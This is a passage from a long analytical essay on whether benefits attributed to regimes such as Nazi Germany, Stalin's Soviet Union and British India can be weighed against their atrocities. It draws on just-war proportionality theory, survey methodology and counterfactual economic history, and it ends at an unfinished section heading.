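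The Council did not decide whether colonisation had played a positive role. The rest of the law remained in force, including its first article, which expresses the nation's gratitude to those who took part in France's "work" in Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia and Indochina. One can think that French rule did some good and still object to the deleted clause, because it fixed what teachers should conclude before they had looked at the evidence. A law requiring them to teach that colonisation had been wholly negative would have had the same fault.

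### Broszat and Friedländer

In the 1980s, German historians argued more carefully about whether anyone could study the Third Reich as ordinary history. Martin Broszat, who directed the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich, published "A Plea for the Historicisation of National Socialism" in 1985. He thought that historians condemned the Nazi period so automatically that they had stopped trying to understand it, and that they treated its twelve years as cut off from what came before and after. He wanted them to use the same methods as for any other period, including some sympathy with how people at the time saw their lives.

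One of Broszat's examples was social policy. During the war, the German Labour Front, the Nazi organisation that had replaced the trade unions, drew up a plan for general old-age pensions and health care. Broszat noticed similarities to the Beveridge Report of 1942, on which Britain later based its welfare state, and to West German pension reforms of the 1950s. He thought historians could trace these connections as part of the history of modern social policy without approving of the regime.

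Saul Friedländer, an Israeli historian, was not convinced. He had survived the war as a child hidden in a French Catholic school, and his parents had been murdered at Auschwitz. He agreed that no subject should be off limits and did not accuse Broszat of defending Nazism, but he worried that if historians wrote more and more about pensions, holidays and village life, the crimes might come to look like one topic among many. He also doubted that historians could describe normal life under the Nazis separately from the crimes, because both belonged to the same system and many ordinary people knew something of what was happening.

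The pension plan supports him to some extent. Its benefits were meant for members of the *Volksgemeinschaft*, the racially defined "people's community", and not for those the regime had cast out of it. A historian who compares the plan with Beveridge's without mentioning this exclusion has not described it accurately. The same is true of the regime's marriage loans, introduced in 1933. The state lent up to 1,000 Reichsmarks to couples who met racial and medical conditions, and cancelled a quarter of the debt for each child. Someone who puts "support for families" on the credit side, as Eva Herman's admirers might, omits the fact that the regime wanted fewer families of the kinds it excluded.

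Broszat could accept all of this. He had not asked historians to leave out the racial conditions, and a history that included them would still be the kind he wanted. In their 1987 letters, the two men argued more sharply about who was able to write it. Broszat contrasted the scholarly approach of younger German historians with the memories of the victims, which he called "mythical", though he meant this respectfully and thought they deserved a place. Friedländer asked why a German who had grown up in the Hitler Youth should be thought any freer of his past than a Jew who had grown up in hiding. Nazi Party files that came to light after Broszat's death listed him as a member from 1944, when he was 17.

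A historian can therefore study Nazi pensions without softening her judgment of the regime if she asks of every policy whom it served, whom it excluded and what it helped the regime to do, because those questions will keep leading her back to the crimes. Friedländer did something similar but started from the crimes. His *Nazi Germany and the Jews*, published in two volumes in 1997 and 2007, after Broszat's death in 1989, sets the diaries of victims beside the decisions of officials.

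### When Germans say that Nazism had good sides

Pollsters have to make this kind of judgment about ordinary people from much less evidence. In 2001 a group of German researchers agreed on a questionnaire to measure far-right attitudes. Its section on trivialising Nazism has three statements: that National Socialism also had its good sides, that historians have greatly exaggerated its crimes, and that without the extermination of the Jews people would now regard Hitler as a great statesman. Respondents usually choose one of five answers, ranging from complete rejection to complete agreement, with "partly" in the middle.

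Researchers in Bielefeld surveyed about 2,000 people by telephone in 2025 for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's Mitte study. Six per cent agreed with the statement about Hitler as a statesman, and another 9 per cent chose "partly". To count as trivialising Nazism overall, a respondent has to agree, on average, with all three statements. Only 1.5 per cent did, down from 4 per cent two years earlier. DW's *Study* (2025) reported that far-right extremism in Germany was worrying but not on the rise.

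A year later, the Leipzig Authoritarianism Study's findings were gloomier. The study uses face-to-face interviews, which Decker, Heller and colleagues (2026) present as one of its strengths in *Der aufhaltsame Aufstieg des Autoritären*. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Leipziger Autoritarismus Studie 2026* (2026), far-right attitudes had risen for the second time in a row, on almost every scale. The announcement reports that 23.2 per cent wanted a "single strong party" to embody the *Volksgemeinschaft*, the Nazis' own word, and that about a quarter agreed in part. It combines the two groups to claim that nearly half the population supports the demand.

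Counting "partly" answers as agreement would raise support for the statement about Hitler in the Mitte study from 6 to 15 per cent. Some people who answer "partly" are surely hiding agreement that they expect the interviewer to dislike. Others may have no opinion or think the statement is half true. Decker and colleagues devote a chapter to this problem, which they describe in terms of response style, social desirability and latent agreement.

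The Thuringia Monitor, a regular survey of one eastern German state, also includes a question about Nazism's "good sides" but offers only four answers, two agreeing and two disagreeing. Someone who would have said "partly" must choose to agree or disagree, so the results are not directly comparable with those from Leipzig or Bielefeld. The 2007 *Stern* poll is harder still to compare because its question included examples.

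Agreement is also hard to interpret. As with Tajani's remark about Mussolini, a respondent who is thinking of the roads may be making only a historical claim, and may think the regime monstrous. The statement about Hitler is even more ambiguous, because it is a prediction about his reputation. Joachim Fest, a conservative biographer who did not admire Hitler, wrote in 1973 that if Hitler had been assassinated at the end of 1938, few people would have hesitated to call him one of Germany's greatest statesmen. Someone could agree with Fest and still think those people would have been badly wrong, since by 1938 the regime had already built concentration camps, forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people and stripped Jews of their citizenship.

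The researchers can reply that they are not trying to infer what one person thinks from one answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 people in 1,000 approve of Nazism and 40 of them say it had good sides. If a tenth of the other 950 also say this because they are thinking of the roads, then 135 people agree with the statement, and fewer than a third of them approve of Nazism. But people who are thinking only of roads are unlikely to say that historians have exaggerated the crimes. If 30 of the people who approve and only 5 of the others agree with all three statements, then six in seven of the people who agree with all three approve of Nazism.

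So the combined score is decent evidence of sympathy with Nazism, but agreement that it had "good sides" is weak evidence on its own. Pollsters could learn more by also asking what the good sides were and whether they make the crimes any less serious. Someone who names the motorways but says they don't make the crimes less serious has not trivialised those crimes, though he has the history partly wrong, since the Autobahns did little to end unemployment.

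## Which kinds of benefit may be set against killing

Someone who says the motorways make Nazi crimes less serious assumes that roads are the kind of benefit that can be weighed against murder. Philosophers have tested that assumption most carefully in the ethics of war, because anyone who thinks some wars are justified has to explain how a good cause could permit killing innocent civilians.

Part of the explanation is a condition called proportionality. A war, or a single attack within it, is wrong if the harm it does is excessive compared with the relevant good it does. A relevant good is a benefit of a kind that can count toward justifying a harm. Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), gives the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 as an example. NATO had a just cause for war, meaning an aim that can make fighting permissible, such as resisting an invasion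 or stopping a genocide. But sending troops would have risked a global nuclear war, and most people think that risk would have made intervening horribly wrong.

### Hurka's restriction

On the simplest view, every good effect of a war is relevant. James Turner Johnson, a historian of the just war tradition, holds that the "total good" a war does must exceed its "total evil". The philosopher Douglas Lackey is more lenient and would permit a war with a just cause unless it does "a great deal more harm than good". Hurka thinks both count too many of a war's good effects.

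Suppose, with invented numbers, that driving out an invader would justify 1,000 civilian deaths as a side effect, but the only workable campaign would kill 3,000. The war would also end a recession through military spending, speed up the development of nuclear power, and satisfy soldiers who are tired of training and eager to fight. Hurka uses all three examples, and he thinks none of these benefits helps justify the other 2,000 deaths. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), he adds that a war might inspire more profound art, which seems to him just as irrelevant.

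He concludes that the relevant goods are those contained in the war's just causes. If the aim is to drive out an invader, the country's freedom counts, including that of people who will live there a century later. So the famine relief in the canal case would not fail his test merely because it began years after the digging.

Hurka does not limit harms the way he limits benefits. If a war causes a recession or slows science, that counts against it. He describes this as a thumb on one side of the scale, and a regime's defenders complain of the same imbalance when critics count its remote harms but not its remote benefits. He supports the asymmetry mainly with examples, so it will persuade only people who share his reaction to the recession.

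### Why disarmament counts and science does not

Hurka does count some benefits that go beyond a war's original purpose. He borrows a distinction from a 1993 article on the Gulf War by Jeff McMahan and Robert McKim. A sufficient just cause permits a war by itself, while a contributing just cause can only help to justify a war that already has a sufficient one. Hurka thinks most people would have opposed a war fought only to free Afghan women from the Taliban. Once the Taliban had harboured terrorists, which he regards as a sufficient cause, the women's freedom became a further reason for fighting. Similarly, Iraq's weapons did not justify a war by themselves, but once Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the coalition could also aim to disarm it.

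Punishment works similarly. A court may not jail a man just because he is likely to rob a bank. If he robs one, it may lengthen his sentence to protect the public, but not because the prison workshop needs a carpenter. Disarming an aggressor is like protecting the public, while scientific progress is like the carpentry.

The difference is harder to define. Hurka admits that he can find no feature that all contributing causes share, and calls them "just the items on a list". In *Proportionality and Necessity* he suggests a causal test for some goods. If Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's and raised the world price, expelling him would have prevented a great deal of economic harm. Hurka thinks this benefit would have counted because it would have come from achieving the just cause. A boom in the arms industry does not count because it comes only from the means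 of achieving that cause.

Hurka treats peace the same way. The coalition that fought the Gulf War brought Western and Arab governments together, and those contacts helped produce the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians. Peace in Palestine would have saved lives, but he thinks it would not have counted in the war's favour, because it would have come from building the coalition and not from freeing Kuwait.

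McMahan offers what seems a better explanation in *Proportionate Defense*. Suppose an aggressor has impoverished a neighbour, and the aggressor's defeat lets the neighbour prosper. The neighbour's recovery can count in favour of harming the aggressors because they were responsible for its poverty. But they do not have to suffer to increase a third country's arms exports, since they were not responsible for its lack of sales. McMahan also points out that Hurka's causal test doesn't account for one of Hurka's own examples. The pleasure citizens take in a victory results from achieving the just cause, yet Hurka agrees that it is irrelevant.

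### An argument that McMahan withdrew

McMahan was once stricter than Hurka. His *Just Cause for War* (2005) argued that a war without a just cause cannot meet any of the other conditions of a just war. He also argued that if only certain goods can justify a war, it "makes no sense" to let other goods help justify it. Philosophers call this the No Sense Argument.

In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), McMahan explains why he gave up his earlier view. One mistake was to assume that a good too small to justify killing by itself can't contribute to a justification. He imagines a government that censors the press, restricts religion, rigs elections and forces people into jobs. Perhaps none of these wrongs alone would justify killing the officials responsible, but all of them together might.

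His other mistake was to overlook the difference between two groups of victims. Some people are liable to harm, meaning that they have lost their right not to suffer it by being responsible for a wrongful threat. An invading soldier may be liable. Harm to him is proportionate in what McMahan calls the narrow sense if it does not exceed what he is liable to. Other people, such as a child living near an arms factory, are not liable to any harm. Harming them requires a lesser-evil justification, meaning that the harm must prevent a substantially greater harm to others. If it does, it is proportionate in the wide sense.

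McMahan thinks the old argument still works for harm to people who are liable. A soldier may be liable to be killed to stop his invasion, but not to help a factory expand. McMahan sees no reason to count only the just cause when the people harmed are not liable. If America's entry into the Second World War had caused economic hardship for some British civilians, much larger economic gains for other British civilians could have outweighed it. That example involves only economic harms and benefits, however, and he agrees with Hurka that economic benefits to some people are unlikely to outweigh the deaths of others.

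### Kamm's invaders and criminals

The American philosopher Frances Kamm criticised the No Sense Argument in *Ethics for Enemies* (2011). In one of her cases, country A invades country B, and B can stop the invasion only by killing more of A's soldiers than its defence alone would justify. If B gives in, country C will immediately attack A and kill those same soldiers and many others, but C will not attack if B fights. Kamm thinks it is permissible for B to fight.

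In another case, an army bombs an arms store, and the raid reduces the food supply of the civilians nearby. The military gain alone would be too small to justify this harm, but the explosions also frighten off criminals who were about to murder all of those civilians. Kamm thinks the civilians' survival counts in favor of the raid, although protecting them from murderers was not an aim of the war.

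In both of these cases at least some of the people who bear the harm would otherwise have suffered one as bad or worse. Her hardest case removes that feature. Put into numbers, an army's just cause can justify killing 1,000 enemy civilians as a side effect, but the only attack that will work kills 1,100. The attack will also save 2,000 different enemy civilians. Kamm tentatively thinks the army may go ahead, subject to two limits:

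- The extra 100 deaths must be unavoidable if the army is to achieve its just cause. If it could win by killing only 1,000, it may not kill 100 more in order to save the 2,000.
- Saving the 2,000 must be a condition of the attack and not its aim. A man who buys a house because he likes the garden, but would not have bought it with a leaking roof, has a sound roof as a condition of his purchase and not as its aim.

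McMahan accepts most of her verdicts but doubts that the difference between aims and conditions explains them. He thinks it is, if anything, better to intend to save people than merely to act on condition that somebody will be saved. He explains the food-supply case by saying that the raid leaves those civilians better off than they would otherwise have been. In the hardest case, he thinks saving the 2,000 can justify the extra 100 deaths as the lesser evil. He also thinks that if enough people would be saved, an army could justifiably kill the 100 even when it didn't need to in order to win.

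Kamm lets disarmament and deterrence count only when they follow from harm that the original just cause already required. Hurka's *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War* (2014) objects that they can justify additional harm. None of the three suggests that an economic boom or a work of art could do so.

### Testing the restriction on computers

Cyberattacks are a useful test because many kill nobody. *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* (2023) calls theories like Hurka's the "Restrictive View" and defends a "Permissive View", on which every foreseeable good and harm counts, though not equally. On this view, harm someone does directly weighs more than harm he merely fails to prevent, and a benefit to people who have behaved unjustly may even weigh against an act.

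In 2021 Colonial Pipeline paid hackers a ransom worth $4.4 million, and the FBI seized back about $2.3 million of it. Defenders of the Permissive View would count the recovered money as a benefit, along with the experience the investigators gained and the encouragement to other victims to come forward. They also imagine an operation that only tracks an attacker's network. If it harms hardly anyone, they think it would be odd to ignore the money it saves. And if economic benefits count in that case, they ask why those benefits should stop counting when an operation does more harm.

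Hurka's critics also have a good argument for counting economic benefits. Hurka counts economic harm against a war, but nobody can work out whether a war does economic harm overall without considering its economic benefits too. His critics would also count radar among the benefits of the Second World War if people could have foreseen that the war would lead to it. Radar existed before the war, though the fighting greatly sped up its development.

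The cyber cases show that economic goods can count against economic losses, or against a few hours without the internet, but they are weak evidence about killing. The article also leaves open whether many small benefits can together outweigh one grave harm, as a defence of motorways requires. A person with forty years left has about 21 million minutes, enough to give 4.2 million drivers five minutes each. On the Permissive View, the drivers' five minutes count for something, but it does not follow that anyone may kill a man to provide them, and hardly anybody thinks that they may.

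Governments may abuse a permissive rule by finding benefits wherever they want to attack. According to the article, the Permissive View describes the ideal morality, while practical rules should be stricter because people make mistakes and break rules. That is a strong reason for strict rules about killing prisoners, since the officials who estimate the benefits would often also choose the victims.

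### Atrocities without a just cause

On Hurka's view, a contributing just cause counts only if there is also a sufficient one. Nazi Germany had no just cause for invading Poland or murdering its Jews, so later benefits cannot help justify either. In *Proportionality and Necessity* he writes that an aggressor "can produce no relevant benefits". He does not infer that every soldier on the aggressor's side deserves blame, because soldiers usually can't be expected to judge their country's war aims.

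McMahan reaches nearly the same result by asking what the victims were responsible for. The prisoners who died building V-2 rockets were not responsible for the fact that nobody had yet been to the Moon, so they were not liable to suffer any harm to change that. Likewise, the canal workers were not responsible for the famine. Hurka thinks people can sometimes lose their protection without being responsible for a wrong. His *Liability and Just Cause* (2007) argues that soldiers may be attacked because they freely gave up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers when they joined the army. That argument does not apply to labour camp prisoners, who gave up no such right.

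McMahan concedes that even a war without a just cause could in principle be permissible as the lesser evil if it prevented a great enough harm, though he thinks a war with unjustified aims will have few or no good effects to weigh. So on his view an atrocity's lack of a just cause does not quite settle whether it was permissible, which also depends on how the harm it prevented compares with the harm it caused.

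He offers some figures, while warning that their precision is artificial. Perhaps it is permissible to kill five innocent people, but not six, as a side effect of saving 100. Killing five as a means of saving 100 would be wrong, and might be wrong even to save 300, but it would be permissible to save 10,000. If the same ratios hold for larger numbers, and the 20,000 deaths were only a side effect of the digging, as the commander may insist, the canal would have to save 400,000 people. That would take 800 years. If the deaths count as a means, a ratio of 2,000 to one would require saving 40 million. The 25,000 survivors fall far short of both figures, as they do of the deontologists' thresholds.

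Kamm's cases help even less, because a byproduct that nobody foresaw cannot have been a condition of anyone's decision. In her easier cases, the good also goes to the people who would otherwise bear the harm, which rarely happens in an atrocity. The Dutch famine contains a small exception. A child with coeliac disease who went hungry, but recovered because there was no bread, may have been better off on balance than if food had kept arriving. But the blockade plainly harmed the people who starved, and the child's recovery did nothing for them.

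Regimes that commit atrocities sometimes have a just cause. The Soviet Union had one when Germany invaded it in 1941, and the Allies had one when they bombed Hiroshima in 1945. A defender of the Hiroshima bombing can argue that it shortened the war. Under Hurka's restriction, the defender cannot also justify the bombing by arguing that the bomb programme advanced nuclear power.

### From wars to regimes

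Hurka compares war with individual self-defence but calls such comparisons suggestive, not decisive. Applying his restriction to regimes needs similar care, because the restriction concerns only what can justify killing, and governments also do things that need no just cause, such as building roads.

It is quite safe to infer that a benefit that can't justify civilian deaths in war can't justify a massacre either. Just war theory has a separate rule against deliberately attacking civilians, and proportionality mainly limits how many people may die as a side effect of attacking something else. If an economic boom can't justify the deaths of families who live near an arms factory, it is hard to see how it could justify rounding up families and shooting them.

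The step is much less safe for smaller harms, because an economic good can justify some coercion. Most people accept that governments may take houses to build railways if the owners receive a fair price. If a regime forced 1,000 villagers to move for a dam but paid them well and rehoused them nearby, its defenders could reasonably cite the electricity in a way they could not if the regime had drowned the villagers.

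Whether some byproducts count as benefits also depends on what they are used for. McMahan criticises the laws of war for weighing civilian deaths against "military advantage", whatever the advantage is for. In a war of genocide, a successful attack helps the killers reach more victims, so its success is not a good. Likewise, an efficient railway is not a benefit while it carries people to a death camp, though it may become one when it carries commuters years later.

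### From decisions to verdicts

Proportionality is mainly a test for someone deciding what to do, whereas condemnation comes after the act. Hurka's test has a subjective version, which considers expected consequences, and an objective version, which considers actual ones. Only the objective version could count a benefit that nobody expected, and only if that benefit were a relevant good.

How much blame someone deserves is a separate question. McMahan points out that proportionality in defence depends on the harm an act will prevent, while proportionality in punishment depends on the wrong a person did and how culpable he was. Suppose a burglar smashes a bedroom window, letting out gas that would have killed the sleeping family. They are better off because he came, but he knew nothing about the gas and meant to rob them. He still wronged them, and their luck gives a judge little reason to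 blame him less.

A historian who condemns a regime is in much the same position as that judge. If the regime's officials foresaw a benefit and acted because of it, the benefit becomes part of their defense, and she has to ask whether it was large enough and of the right kind to be set against the killing.

### Lives saved by a discovery

Hurka's restriction would probably exclude medical discoveries, even though they seem to give a regime's defenders a better argument than roads do, since their benefit, like the harm of killing, is counted in lives. His example of the Oslo Accords shows that even preventing violence does not count if it comes about in the wrong way, and a vaccine that army doctors happened to discover would also be a product of the means of fighting.

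McMahan's approach is more favourable. He thinks that preventing a harm, such as death from disease, is more likely to weigh against killing than what he calls a pure enhancement, such as making rich people richer. But this distinction does not separate medical benefits from economic ones. A cure for baldness is close to a pure enhancement, whereas higher wages in a very poor country may keep children alive. Defenders of the Permissive View make a similar point, arguing that economic goods are rarely *merely* economic.

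One way to settle the matter is to vary the benefit in Kamm's hardest case in three ways. The attack still kills 100 more civilians than the just cause can justify. In the first two versions, it also still saves 2,000 others, which is McMahan's ratio of five deaths to every 100 people saved. They survive in the first because the campaign will certainly produce a vaccine, while in the second they are children who survive because their parents find work in arms factories. In the third version, the attack saves nobody but makes 2,000 comfortable families richer.

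Someone who would allow the attack in Kamm's original version but forbid it in all three others agrees with Hurka that how the benefit comes about matters. Someone who would forbid it only when it benefits the comfortable families thinks that what matters is preventing deaths, whether through medical care or wages. The second view seems more plausible, because a child saved by the vaccine has as much at stake as a child saved from an invading army. Hurka would need more than a list of just causes to explain why only one of them counts.

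## Whether the benefit required the atrocity

In Kamm's hardest case, the army may kill the extra 100 civilians only if it cannot win without killing them. Anyone who weighs a regime's benefits against its killings needs a similar condition, because if a benefit would have come anyway, the killings did not produce it. For example, a man who pushes a passenger off a bus does not get the others to work, because the bus was already taking them there.

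Measuring what an atrocity produced therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. People who say "but they built the motorways" rarely mention that alternative. They seem to assume that the motorways would never have been built without the regime.

### The canal against other plans

The canal appeared to save more lives than it took because it was compared with having no canal. Suppose instead that paid workers would have opened the same canal five years later, with 200 deaths from accidents, and that the famines would have ended on the same date either way, perhaps because a railway reached the villages. Forced labour then added only five years of the canal's benefit. At 500 lives a year, that saved 2,500 people, but forced labour killed 19,800 more workers than the paid project would have.

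On these figures, forced labour would have had to bring the canal forward by almost forty years to save as many people as it killed. If the famines never ended and each canal wore out after fifty years, the later canal would save as many people as the earlier one, so forced labour would save no additional lives to offset those deaths.

The answer changes if we compare the canal with a different alternative. The regime might have hired enough paid workers to open the canal on the original date, or it might have had a worse plan, such as a border fortress that would have killed 30,000 prisoners and fed nobody.

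| What would have happened instead | Deaths among workers | Famine deaths | Overall effect of the forced-labour canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No canal | 20,000 more | 25,000 fewer | 5,000 lives saved |
| Paid workers finish five years later | 19,800 more | 2,500 fewer | 17,300 lives lost |
| Paid workers finish on the same date | 19,800 more | No difference | 19,800 lives lost |
| Prisoners build the fortress | 10,000 fewer | 25,000 fewer | 35,000 lives saved |

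Philosophers of war face the same choice, because a state that stays out of a war will do something else instead. Gregory Kavka proposed comparing the war with whatever the state would most likely have done. McMahan thinks one objection to this is decisive. If the state would otherwise have committed genocide, a war that did slightly less harm would count as proportionate, however many people it killed. Comparing the canal with the fortress is absurd in the same way, because the canal looks better the more murderous the commander's other plans were.

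McMahan thinks comparing the war with the best permissible alternative has the opposite fault, because it turns a limit on harm into a duty to do as much good as possible. Hurka suggested using the least beneficial alternative that morality permits. McMahan replies with the example of a state that would have collected debts from poor countries if it had not gone to war. It seems arbitrary to count the debtors' relief in favour of a war that kills bystanders.

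McMahan's own solution uses two tests. Proportionality compares an act with doing nothing about the threat, while necessity compares it with other ways of achieving the same aim. By a plain count of lives, the canal passes the first test and fails the second. It would fail the second even if forced labour were slightly more reliable. If forced labour had a 95 per cent chance of producing a canal and paid labour had a 90 per cent chance, the difference would be worth 1,250 lives on average, far fewer than 19,800.

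A historian and a moral critic may need to compare an atrocity with different alternatives. To work out what forced labour contributed, a historian asks what would probably have happened without it. A critic judging a commander asks what else the commander could have done. The commander can't defend himself by saying that he would otherwise have done something worse.

People defend real canals this way. Soviet prisoners dug the canal that brings Volga water to Moscow, and more than 20,000 of them died. A column in The Moscow Times (2010) quotes a Russian engineer who admits that many people died and says he has no love for Stalin, but who thinks "there was no other way to do it" given "the conditions of the time". Stalin's government had created many of those conditions, including the supply of prisoners. Two decades earlier, New York had used paid workers to bring water roughly a hundred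 miles from the Catskill Mountains. The Soviet Union was much poorer and might have needed longer with paid workers, but the question is then how much longer.

### The V-2, Dora and spaceflight

The German army was interested in rockets before Hitler came to power. In The National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld says that officers arranged in late 1932 for von Braun to write a secret dissertation on them. Hitler's rearmament then provided far more money. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, before the programme's leaders turned to concentration camp prisoners to produce it in 1943. The SS took the first 107 prisoners to what became the Dora camp on 28 August 1943, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp*.

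The engineers had therefore made the breakthrough that mattered for spaceflight before Dora existed. The prisoners enlarged the tunnels and mass-produced the rocket. Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of the 60,000 people whom the SS sent to Dora and its subcamps died there, at least 10,000 of them because of the V-2. V-2 attacks killed a little over 5,000 people, about half as many as died making the rocket there. Up to 10,000 more prisoners may have died working on it elsewhere, though nobody has tried to count them.

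Neufeld attributes most of the other deaths in the Dora camps to a programme for building fighter aircraft underground. Several thousand prisoners died digging new factories near the main camp. None of those factories opened before the war ended, so the digging produced no byproduct to weigh against their deaths.

The prisoners' work on the V-2 contributed to science. The US Army took parts for about 100 of the rockets from the tunnels, and researchers in New Mexico launched many of them. In 1946 one carried a camera that took the first photographs from space. American scientists would have started more slowly without these rockets. But the army had also captured the engineers and their drawings, and American teams were already building research rockets.

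Neufeld thinks the V-2 brought forward both the space launcher and the intercontinental missile by "as much as a decade". He offers no calculation for this expert judgement, but other historians of rocketry give it some support. In the United States, Robert Goddard had already flown the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, but *Robert Goddard Was the Father of American Rocketry*, in Air & Space Magazine, concludes that his secrecy limited his influence. The Soviet Union was an early leader in rocketry, yet an article in War on the Rocks credits captured German scientists with helping it to catch up quickly after the war.

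The ten-year gain in spaceflight comes from comparing a world with the V-2 to one without it. The camp labour at Dora made a much smaller difference. Without it, Germany would probably have built far fewer rockets, fewer people in London and Antwerp would have died, and spaceflight would have lost very little. Anyone who credits the V-2 with ten extra years of satellites must also blame it for ten extra years of nuclear missiles, since the same technology led to both.

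### The motorways

Germans had planned motorways well before 1933. Supporters founded an association in 1926 and drew up detailed plans for a road from Hamburg to Basel through Frankfurt. In 1932 Konrad Adenauer, then mayor of Cologne, opened a motorway from Cologne to Bonn. Italy had opened one near Milan in 1924. The Nazis opposed motorway plans before they came to power, but then took over the association's work.

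The regime built quickly, opening about 3,000 kilometres of motorway by the end of 1938, which a democratic government short of money might not have managed. But most of western Europe built motorways after the war, and West Germany would very likely have done the same. So the regime gave Germans some of their motorways perhaps twenty years early, when few of them owned cars. In the war it started, retreating German troops then blew up many of the network's bridges.

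The roads did little for unemployment either. At the peak in 1936, about 125,000 people worked on the building sites, roughly 2 per cent of the six million who had been out of work in early 1933. Counting workers at the firms that supplied cement and machinery might double the figure, but it would still be small.

The German motorways, like Mussolini's drained marshes, are a benefit produced mostly without mass murder. The Nazi regime forced Jews and prisoners of war to work on some sections during the war, but most of the network already existed by then.

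### Soviet industrialisation

Stalin's defenders have a better case for a connection, because his government used violence to get the resources for its factories. It forced peasants onto collective farms and took their grain, partly to pay for imported machinery. In March 1930 alone, 1.4 million peasants took part in riots against the policy, according to VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet Industrialisation*. The article summarises work by the economists Anton Cheremukhin, Mikhail Golosov, Sergei Guriev and Aleh Tsyvinski, who set out to answer the historian Alec Nove's 1962 question of whether Stalin was really necessary.

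In 1928, 87 per cent of Soviet workers were in agriculture but produced only 48 per cent of national income. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024) calculate in *New Russian Economic History* that moving a tenth of the country's workers into industry would have raised national income by 34 per cent, if productivity in each sector had stayed the same. A large gain was therefore available to any government that could move people from farms to factories, and the dispute is about whether doing so required terror.

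Cheremukhin and his co-authors modelled an economy with two sectors, farming and everything else. Their model included wedges, which are gaps between how an economy behaves and how it would behave if markets worked perfectly. For example, if factory workers earn far more than farm workers and yet few people leave the farms, something must be holding them back, and the size of the wage gap indicates how strongly. The Soviet Union had no real market prices, so the economists used quantities to calculate which wedges would have made a market economy produce the same output with the same workers and machines. They then ran the model with the wedges and productivity growth of tsarist Russia before 1913 to see what would have happened if the old economy had continued.

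On this comparison, Stalin's policies left Soviet consumers worse off by the equivalent of about 24 per cent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940. The economists then assumed, generously, that the Second World War never happened and that productivity grew at its tsarist rate from 1940. In that case, people would have gained about 16 per cent after 1940, but someone born in 1928 would still have been 1 per cent worse off over a lifetime.

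A modest change in the assumptions could reverse a difference of 1 per cent. The figure also leaves out the famine, the camps and the executions. Zhuravskaya and her co-authors estimate that repression and famine under Stalin killed about 11.7 million people between 1922 and 1952. The famine of 1932–33 accounts for 7.9 million of these deaths, the midpoint of estimates ranging from 5 to 10.8 million. Not all of the deaths were tied to the drive to industrialise, but the famine followed directly from collectivisation.

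Tsarist Russia is also a fairly low standard for comparison. The version published in 2017, *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, concludes that monopolies and barriers to new firms had been the main obstacle to industry under the tsars. Soviet policy reduced those obstacles but lowered productivity on farms and in factories. The paper also reports that an economy with the other tsarist problems but without the industrial monopolies would have done significantly better than Stalin's. Breaking up monopolies does not require starving anyone, so this alternative is the equivalent of paying the canal workers.

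The most likely alternative in 1928 was probably to continue the New Economic Policy, under which peasants could sell their grain on the market. How well that would have worked depends heavily on how fast productivity would have grown. At the Japanese rate of 2 per cent a year, the country would have been far richer than under Stalin. At the tsarist rate of 0.5 per cent, Stalin's economy would have started behind but overtaken the New Economic Policy's in income per head by the end of the 1930s. People would still have been worse off under Stalin, because so much of the income went into investment. The economic historian Robert Allen, who takes a more favourable view of Soviet planning, also thinks the country would probably have done better without collectivisation.

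One estimate, published by Korolev in 2021, is more favourable to the Soviet Union. Korolev used other countries' economies to predict how Russia's would have grown without the 1917 revolution, based on how closely they had moved together in the three decades before. He found that Russia would have grown steadily through the 1920s but would generally have ended the 1930s poorer than the Soviet Union actually was. His results for the 1930s depend on the details of his method. Zhuravskaya and colleagues give them much less weight than the work of Cheremukhin and his co-authors, though Guriev co-wrote both Zhuravskaya's paper and Cheremukhin's.

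None of this quite answers Genovese's argument about the war, because a country can have less food and clothing and still have more tanks. By 1940 the Soviet economy did have more labour and capital in industry than it would have had on the tsarist trend, and this may have mattered a great deal in 1941. But to defend the famine on these grounds, someone would have to show that the country could not have armed itself without collectivisation. That is much harder, since collectivisation reduced farm output so badly that it undermined the machinery imports it was meant to pay for.

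### Railways in India

*Railroads of the Raj* (Donaldson, 2018) gives the best measurement of any benefit credited to these regimes. Before the railways, most goods in India travelled by bullock, at no more than 30 kilometres a day, whereas a train could cover 600. The British government had 67,247 kilometres of track open by 1930.

Donaldson collected records of crops, prices and rainfall for hundreds of districts. He compared each district's farm income before and after the railway arrived, allowing for yearly changes that affected the whole country. Income per acre, adjusted for prices, was about 16 per cent higher once a district had a railway. He attributed roughly half of this to cheaper trade, which let districts sell what they grew best and buy the rest.

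The railways themselves probably caused the gains. The government might have built lines where it already expected farming to prosper, but Donaldson points out that military motives usually came first. He also looked at more than 40,000 kilometres of lines that officials had planned, in some cases after surveying every metre, but never built. If planners had been picking districts that were about to grow richer, income should have risen along these unbuilt lines too, but it did not.

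These results count against the Indian nationalist historian Romesh Dutt, who wrote that railways added nothing to the produce of the land. But Donaldson's baseline is a district without a railway in British-ruled India. A defender of the empire needs to compare British India with an India that Britain had never conquered, and no district provides that comparison. Japan, which was never a colony, opened its first railway in 1872 with the help of British loans and engineers. Indian rulers might have done the same, or the subcontinent might have split into hostile states whose railways stopped at the border. Nobody knows which would have happened, and we can't infer it from Donaldson's 16 per cent figure.

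The other costs and gains are no easier to add up. Qoshe's *Did European rule in Asia and Africa really make colonised people poorer?*, a column from *The Spectator*, uses the example of India's public debt. Nationalists called the interest payments a drain on the country, but the loans also paid for irrigation canals, so a full account has to include what farmers gained from the water. The writer thinks a full account is impossible. If so, certainty that the empire enriched India is as hard to justify as certainty that it impoverished the country.

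British India's railways were mostly a product of ordinary government, financed by investors and taxpayers. They therefore have no bearing on the condemnation of the Amritsar massacre, just as Nazi Germany's motorways have no bearing on the condemnation of Auschwitz.

### The chemists whom Germany drove out

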